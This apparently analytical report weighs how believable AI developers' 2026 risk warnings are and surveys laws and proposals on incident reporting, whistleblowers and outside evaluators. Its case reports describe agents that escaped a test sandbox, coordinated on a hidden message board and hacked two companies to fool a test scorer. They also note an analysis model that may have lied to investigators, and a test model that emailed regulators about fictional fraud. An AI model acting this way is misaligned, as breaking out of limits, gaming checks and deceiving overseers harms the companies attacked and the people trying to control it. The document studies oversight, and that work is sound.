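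Another study compared a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people to one with a 99% chance of killing one million. Expected deaths are about the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm. There were similar differences among 498 elected local officials, who considered a loss of public revenue. A sample of 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely but major risk from AI than for warning of a likely, smaller one.

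This fear biases even an expert who wants exactly what the overseer wants. Suppose an expert suffers one unit of blame for a false alarm and four for staying silent before a disaster. To minimize blame, the expert should warn only if the probability of disaster is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An overseer whose stopping threshold is 1% will then hear nothing about dangers between 1% and 20%. The expert's threshold is higher still if nobody would learn that the expert had seen the danger, because the expert would then risk little blame by staying silent. Morris's good advisor, who suppresses warnings to avoid looking biased, is in a similar position.

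The fear of blame seems to be justified. In one of the ten studies, people thought warning was less justifiable if the danger didn't materialize, and a sample of judges and lawyers made the same error. But the studies measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations. The differences were mostly well under one point on the scale, and even the people who had to give their names were on average slightly inclined to warn. The two storms being compared also differed in the number of deaths as well as the probability. The studies are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show how many real warnings it suppresses.

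The science communicators interviewed for *Public backlash against science communicators* (2026) all reported or assumed that colleagues had censored themselves after public hostility, though often only for a time. Several noticed that the most visible scientists are the ones who can tolerate abuse. An overseer who judges expert opinion by who speaks in public may therefore hear mostly from these scientists, whose views of the risk may not be typical.

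Caviola and colleagues propose systems that let experts warn anonymously. These would protect dishonest warners as well as honest ones, and the overseer could not examine the advisor's record and interests. A trusted intermediary could check an expert's credentials and conflicts of interest while keeping the name secret. Asking every expert for a risk estimate at regular intervals would also help, since nobody would then have to volunteer an alarm. Experts can protect themselves to some extent by stating how likely the disaster is. In another of the studies, when a disaster never came, people blamed the warner less and trusted the warner more if the original warning had included a probability.

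## Case reports: warnings about AI from companies, employees and AI systems

Experts who fear blame may keep quiet about a danger, but the leading AI companies spent much of 2026 warning about their own products, often while trying to raise money. Five questions help to weigh such a warning. What did the speaker stand to gain if people believed it? Would the speaker have said the same thing if it were false? What did the speaker lose or risk by saying it? Could an outsider check it? What happened afterwards? The second question is in effect about the warning's likelihood ratio, and the answers to the others help to estimate it. The table gives short answers, some of which are matters of judgement.

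| Warning | Possible gain | Would the speaker have given it if it were false? | Cost of giving it | What outsiders could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026: Anthropic's paper on AI that builds AI | Investors' attention, and limits that also bind rivals | Possibly | Little | Public test results, but not the company's own data | A similar warning from OpenAI, and a new Anthropic model |
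| July 2026: OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in by its agents | Some credit for candour | Very unlikely | Embarrassment | A great deal, within limits OpenAI set | An outside investigation |
| July 2026: employees' letter on slowing AI | Government help with a slowdown | Unlikely, though some may have followed their colleagues | Little for most signers | Who signed, but not what they knew | Amodei's call for a slower pace in September |
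| November 2026: Amodei's call for legislation | Rules that burden rivals more | Possibly | Some, if rivals don't adopt the same limits | Part of what Anthropic promised to do itself | A cool reception |
| December 2026: joint statement on weaknesses in encryption | Freedom to continue the research | Unlikely | An early upgrade of the companies' own systems | Very little, except for the government | Government statements meant to calm the public |
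| 2025: an AI system's email about fraud, in a test | Nothing obvious | Yes, since the fraud was fictional | Nothing | Everything, for the testers | Nothing outside the test |

### A danger that advertises the product

On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might become able to design and train their own successors, and that people could then lose control of them. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Anthropic expected to pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that one company could pause immediately, but argued that this would achieve much less and would put another company in the lead.

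The timing made people suspicious. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing three days earlier, soon after investors valued it at a reported $965 billion. OpenAI filed on 8 June, the same day its leaders proposed an international body that could slow AI development. On 9 June, Anthropic released its most capable public model so far. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" meant to soften a public backlash. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* also raised the possibility that the warning was marketing hype, and noted that Anthropic had recently called another model too powerful to release.

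It makes sense to treat a car maker's report of faulty brakes as a confession, and so to believe it, because nobody wants faulty brakes. People often treat other companies' warnings about their own products the same way, but a model that can find security flaws no human has noticed is dangerous because of the same ability that customers will pay for. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first. An announcement like this can both reassure governments and impress investors.

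The theoretical case for believing a reluctant company's warning fails if the overseer is unlikely to respond by stopping the product. Suppose an alarming announcement would raise the value of a $965 billion company by 1%, or about $9.7 billion, and a ban would cost it $50 billion. The company gains from the announcement, whether or not the warning is true, unless it makes a ban at least 19 percentage points more likely. A company's warnings are therefore more believable when the government seems ready to act on them.

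Around the time of the June paper, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That account doesn't link the order to the paper, but the order shows that a developer can quickly lose customers if its models seem dangerous to the government.

Favaro and Clark qualified several of the paper's most striking figures, which is some evidence of sincerity. They reported that a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but wrote that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They also reported that their best model suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken in 64% of 129 moments from research sessions, but disclosed that they had picked moments when the researcher had gone off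 course. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An advertiser would probably have left out these qualifications, although a careful persuader might include them to seem trustworthy.

Outsiders could check only part of the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. But Anthropic chose which of its internal figures to publish, and it used Claude to judge the next steps and the success of coding sessions.

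### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects that the real danger is already here, in job losses, surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about future catastrophes to draw attention away from such harms. Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. In March 2023, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it. At the time, legislators were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act.

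The executives' failure to pause is good evidence that they gave up little by issuing warnings. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because someone who sincerely feared the technology might still refuse to stop alone. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic and before the laws that Kayser-Bril has in mind. Even if his fear was sincere, he could later have benefited from expressing it.

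A true warning can still distract legislators. If they have time for only one bill, they have to compare the harms, and they can't judge which is greater from the companies' motives. The charge of distraction fits predictions that machines will escape human control in a few years better than it fits warnings about an attack that has already happened.

### A break-in that outsiders could examine

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach led the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

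OpenAI is unlikely to have invented this story, because the victims could have contradicted it and it made the company look careless as well as technically impressive. But Hugging Face had locked the agents out on 13 July, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the incident secret for long. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence of how candid it would be about a failure that nobody else had noticed.

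OpenAI then gave access to three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through a message board they set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored the test.

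The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in depth with nine of its researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI supplied for the analysis. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They later received nearly 1,200 from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To find out what was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

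OpenAI still controlled what the investigators could ask and publish. It set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, although they could state whether it had removed anything important. The agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, because many tasks could not be solved by the permitted method, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

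The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires outsiders to be able to run the model, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour. There was far too much material to read, so the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it lied to them.

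OpenAI admitted in its own report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This admission is informative to an overseer because it does not promote the company. Wijk and colleagues describe one missed opportunity. Agents had already caused an outage on 4 July by misusing a software repository. OpenAI then paused some tests and replaced the repository, but it approved new tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating through the replacement the next day.

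### Twelve hundred signatures

A week after OpenAI revealed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed the letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

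Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to become very rich; *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) mentions "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" among them. Their warning went against their own interest less than it might seem. A slowdown could have reduced the value of their shares, but they asked for the means to slow down later, which required no immediate sacrifice. OpenAI's employees also took little risk by signing, because the company endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

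TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees signed another letter, which urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Signing this one probably took more courage, because both companies were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time and the signers were opposing a deal their employers might want.

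The number of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" is also hard to interpret. Nobody knows how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign. The signers work with the technology, but many rely on the same internal evidence and talk to one another, so 1,200 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,200 independent judgements.

### Capture, or a company following its own advice

Anthropic had already listed its shares, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, when Amodei called for legislation on 30 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had reported the listing ten days earlier. His warning therefore can't have been an attempt to attract buyers before the listing. The valuation also suggests that months of public warnings hadn't frightened investors away.

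Critics had another explanation, *regulatory capture*, in which a company bends the rules that govern it to its own benefit. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, used this phrase about Amodei's plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to sideline competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Lowe Doescher (2026) argues on financial grounds that Anthropic must keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

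A company that wants to capture a regulator may still be right about the danger. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks AI needs regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. An overseer who takes this view can accept the companies' warnings about AI and have someone else write the rules.

Anthropic's conduct is consistent with both sincerity and regulatory capture. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. He also proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Adopting such rules early is a sacrifice if rivals never follow, but a head start if the rules become law and rivals have to catch up.

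The speed limit is harder to explain as regulatory capture than most rules would be. It would probably constrain the company that has automated most of its research more than any other, and Hashim and colleagues mention a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. But a leading company might also welcome a rule that keeps competitors from overtaking it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and an overseer would need the figures to check this. So far the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

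### A warning without the details

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography during tests of unreleased models. Both companies said the public faced no immediate threat, but they declined to describe the flaws or to reveal how and exactly when the researchers had discovered them.

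The companies had been warning the government privately since the summer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

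A secret warning attracts no customers or investors, so the months of silence are evidence against the idea that the warning was marketing. The companies had more to gain from the public statement, which was mostly a reassurance. They used it to argue that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Neither the companies nor the government said which encryption standards were affected, or whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that this silence led to speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. On 2 December, the NSA had called for faster encryption upgrades, and in a separate statement that day it and other agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world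 is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared that week.

Anthropic had handled other findings more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. At the end of November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers examined the attack and judged it impractical. Because Anthropic had published the evidence, experts could calm the public, which they couldn't do for the secret findings.

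The companies had a good reason for secrecy, since the details might help attackers. The public has to rely mainly on the NSA to check the claims, but the NSA also breaks codes, so its interests may differ from the public's. The companies' treatment of their own systems is better evidence. They had planned to move to the new encryption standards several years from now, but they now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. Spending money to move sooner would make little sense if they thought the weaknesses were trivial. Outsiders can also check part of the move, because anyone who connects to a server can find out which encryption it uses.

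### When a cost makes a warning credible

A report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines *costly signals* as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down or breaks its word. The table shows how the four kinds of cost that CSET distinguishes apply to AI companies.

| Kind of cost | How it works | Example | Weakness |
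|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The sender makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators | The company can rewrite the promise |
| Sunk cost | The sender accepts the cost from the start | Money already spent on upgrading encryption early | The spending may be worthwhile even if the danger is small |
| Instalment cost | The sender pays in the future | Keeping the 14-day speed limit in force | The company can stop paying |
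| Reducible cost | The sender pays up front but can recover the money later | Research that makes models easier to interpret | Profitable research is little sacrifice |

Companies sometimes rewrite their promises. The Star reports that in February Anthropic revised its guidelines to separate what it will avoid unilaterally from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone.

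Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk", TechRadar reports. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a conflict with a powerful customer over a principle. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic exaggerates the risk of catastrophe.

A cost is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the company expected it. CSET notes that signals can be costly by accident, and the Pentagon's decision shocked many observers, so Anthropic may not have foreseen it either. The cost must also be one that an insincere company would have refused to accept. Even then, the cost shows only that the company believes its warning, which may be wrong.

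### Alarms from AI systems

An AI system can also raise an alarm itself. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company, with instructions to act boldly in line with its values. The model found evidence that the company planned to falsify clinical trial results and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration about it.

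The model had nothing obvious to gain, and its warning was reasonable on the evidence it had. But the warning was false, because the testers had made up the fraud. Anthropic cautioned that such behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. Someone who controls the information an AI system receives could use the system to accuse a rival, and the accusation would seem to come from a neutral party.

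The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed in the opposite way. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer that draws on METR's findings, counts three agents that considered warning humans, but METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 or so agents tried to. The two cases involved different models with different instructions, so comparing them can't show what makes an AI system warn humans. But if agents stay silent even when hundreds of others are breaking into a company, their silence at other times is almost no evidence that all is well.

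### The charge of crying wolf

None of the disasters that AI companies fear most has happened, so critics may conclude that the companies and their allies are crying wolf. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, describes people asking whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about an earlier language model. Grace thinks that replying "nobody did" concedes too much, because it accepts that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful. Like Roulston and Smith, she is willing to accept many false alarms to prevent a disaster that would be far worse. She also suspects that people who see real risks keep quiet because they think they will get only one chance to raise the alarm.

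Grace recognizes that this defence could excuse any number of false alarms. Her answer is to collect detailed records of people's predictions and score them. The warnings of 2026 differ in how easily they can be scored. According to The Star, OpenAI predicted that AI able to do AI research with little human involvement would arrive by March 2028, a prediction that can be marked right or wrong. Anthropic called the same development plausible but uncertain, which no outcome could prove wrong.

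Scoring also requires a record of who said what. In December, the frightening predictions about banks came from online speculation, while the AI companies denied any immediate threat. If the banks are still safe in a year, people may wrongly remember that the companies raised a false alarm.

### The missing cases

These cases leave out the dangers that nobody announced, so an overseer can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them. Much of the evidence about those dangers is hidden. VandeHei reports that the government has rejected or pulled back several models without telling the public. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, about two months before the company revealed the break-in. The outside investigation didn't cover that period.

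The cases also can't show what each warning achieved. The break-in, the employees' letter and Amodei's first call for a slower pace all came within about three months, and Amodei might have made that call without the letter. Most of the warnings came from two companies, which compete for the same customers and respond to each other's statements. If one of them is unusually willing to warn, or unusually good at publicity, that alone could explain much of the apparent pattern.

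## Laws and proposals: making AI developers' warnings checkable

Most warnings AI companies gave in 2026 were voluntary, so each company chose what to reveal and when. Lawmakers have started to require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and give outside evaluators access. By December 2026, California and the European Union had such laws in force, and members of Congress had made three serious federal proposals.

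| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What could make warnings more believable | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, fines for false statements, whistleblower protection | Narrow definition of an incident, and no compulsory audit |
| EU AI Act | Duties on powerful general-purpose models apply | Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Depends largely on what the developer detects |
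| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Faster incident reports and a dedicated oversight office | Depends largely on what the developer detects |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | External auditors | Each company hires its own |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release, with independent verification | Relies on private verifiers |
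| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability | Most measures start after 18 months |
| Amodei's principles | Outline for legislation | Compulsory risk assessments and testing, and embedded evaluators | Much of the detail is still missing |

### Written promises and false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways.

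This makes the framework a commitment, but the developer writes it and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, rather like the company in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model that designs its own test. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see that a developer has weakened a promise, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to refuse the change.

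The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The ban covers exaggeration as well as concealment, so in principle it applies to a company that invents a danger to impress investors. But a statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption rightly protects honest mistakes, but it also makes vague forecasts very hard to punish.

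The fines are small. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day. If the state could prove one lie in ten, a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than about $111,000 to the company. Embarrassment may deter lying more than the fines do, especially at a company with shareholders.

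An earlier draft would have checked the companies' claims more directly by requiring annual third-party audits. These would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires large developers to summarize how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. A company that used none still has to address the subject, so readers can take that into account.

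### When silence is informative

If a company must report every danger it finds, its silence is informative. How informative it is depends on what the company is required to report. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

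The definition is narrow. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts even without such harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

This part of the law may not have required OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, one of the year's most serious known failures. Nobody reported any injuries, so the duty to report would depend on the exception for deceiving the developer. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and lawyers could argue about whether their conduct met that exception.

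Suppose 10% of developers have a serious problem in a given year, and they report 90% of the problems that the law covers. If the law covers every serious problem, a developer that reports nothing that year has about a 1% chance of having one. If the law covers only a fifth of them, the chance is about 8%.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, with no billion-dollar threshold. The definition includes serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track such incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

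New York will require faster reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the act closely follows California's law but adds provisions on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendments, describes a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

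Deadlines like these start when the company discovers or identifies an incident, so a company that doesn't look for problems can stay silent without missing a deadline. This is Dye's exception to unravelling. SB 53 limits this excuse somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their own published procedures for assessing risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

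Amodei's first principle would limit the excuse further. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. A missing result would then give an overseer reason for suspicion. The assessment would still need minimum standards, because otherwise a company could satisfy the rule with a test too weak to find anything.

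California exempts incident reports from its public records law. This may make companies more candid, since rivals can't easily learn from the reports, and in Ding's model a confidential channel can reduce the risk of accidents for that reason. But the exemption also keeps the public from knowing whether a company has reported nothing or a great deal. Only the officials who receive the reports can learn from a company's silence, and they need enough expertise to notice when a report is missing.

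### Insiders who warn and turn out to be wrong

SB 53 forbids retaliation against a covered employee who warns with "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Because the belief only has to be reasonable, an employee who misreads good evidence should keep the protection. Employees who had to be right to keep their jobs would warn only when nearly certain. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which an employee can use with only a good-faith belief.

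This protection should lead experts to warn earlier. The expert in an earlier example, who feared blame for false alarms, would warn only if the probability of disaster was above 20%. If legal protection halved that blame, the threshold would fall to about 11%. More of the warnings would then be false. An overseer should expect this and accept it when the possible loss is very large.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that many new dangers from AI may not break any law. SB 53 fills this gap for covered employees. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post notices of employees' rights.

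However, the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem may have to rely on the general law. Late amendments also removed contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI notes that AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Embedded evaluators are probably excluded too, since they work for someone else, even though they may see as much as an employee.

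The law also specifies who may receive the warning, such as the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but it doesn't include journalists. Excluding them makes it less likely that confidential information will reach attackers or rivals, but it also makes going public riskier for an employee who thinks the authorities have ignored a warning.

EU law protects a wider range of people. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. But the directive protects reports of breaches of the law, so a worker who warns of a danger that no rule forbids may have weaker protection than a covered employee in California.

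### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them and engineers rechecked some of their readings. AI companies are moving towards outside evaluation without most of these safeguards. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

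As with credit ratings, a company that hires its own auditor can benefit from shopping around, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor would detect a danger 80% of the time. With one assigned auditor, a dangerous model gets a clean report 20% of the time. If the company can try three auditors whose errors are independent and publish only the best report, that rises to 49%.

Anthropic has begun trying embedded evaluators. In September it chose the consulting firm Accenture, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund would resemble the one in Gujarat, particularly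 if the companies couldn't decide who received the money. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may lose work if its findings frighten them.

In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to staff of METR, which also took part in the investigation at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto publication. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers could better judge the reports if METR could always say whether a redaction had removed anything important, as the investigators at OpenAI could.

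The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make evaluators' pay depend on what they find. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

These conditions don't remove every conflict of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share personnel, have former AI company staff, or rely on charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on existential risks. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds that the employment check in the forum's more detailed standard overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers,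 and that the standard doesn't prevent a company from using future access as leverage.

These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. Someone who hopes for a job or another invitation has a reason to please the company, while someone whose funder worries about extinction may have a reason to find danger. An overseer who can't tell which motive is stronger can't just discount the findings by a fixed amount. However, Bak-Coleman's evidence is about the evaluators' connections and doesn't show that any of them slanted a result.

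The benefits of access may justify some of these risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how well the company monitors its models. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would gain if companies accepted this argument. The argument still holds for the break-in, because the agents acted before the model's release.

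An evaluator also needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies seldom make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. The Gujarat reforms would therefore be easiest to copy for narrower tests, such as whether a model can break into a particular system.

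### The power to stop a release

Evaluators matter more if someone can act on what they find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mid-2026 proposals wouldn't let the evaluator block a model's release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release. In November, Amodei proposed extending this power to training and internal use, subject to a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

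A credible threat to block a model makes a company's warnings more believable, but it also gives the company more reason to hide bad results. The overseer therefore needs better inspection as its powers grow.

The three proposals in Congress combine powers and inspection in different ways. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organisations, whose honesty would depend on who appoints and pays them.

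The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version had sponsors from both parties and called for independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep collecting their own reports.

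The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. This is closer than private evaluation to the system of resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. Government evaluators wouldn't need a company's goodwill to win their next contract, although they might still hope for a job there. The nuclear comparison is limited, because those inspectors check a mature technology against detailed standards, and AI has few such standards.

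Its biggest problem is the timetable, as Hashim and colleagues point out. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a model but would lack the full inspection system for judging when to do so.

### Does liability make companies look for dangers?

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The effect of this liability on warnings would depend on whether developers have to pay for harm they didn't know about.

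Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $400 million of damage. A test that would find the flaw costs $2 million, and fixing it costs $30 million. If the company has to pay for all the damage whether or not it knew about the flaw, skipping the test costs it an average of $20 million. Testing and fixing any flaw found costs an average of $3.5 million, so the company tests.

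If the company has to pay only for flaws it knew about, it faces no penalty for skipping the test, and running it would only create evidence against the company. A law that punishes companies for hiding dangers but not for being unaware of them can therefore discourage them from looking, unless it also requires them to look.

Another weakness of liability for all damage is that it gives the company a reason to fix a flaw but not to report it, since a report could help future plaintiffs. It also works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it. If it also bore the full cost of stopping, its stopping threshold would be ten times as high as the public's.

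These arguments are based on incentives, and the SAFE AI Act is only a draft, so there is no record of how AI developers respond to it. Liability looks most useful for harms a company could afford to pay for. For catastrophic risks, compulsory tests and outside evaluators are more promising because they can work before a disaster happens.

### Keeping companies from shaping the checks

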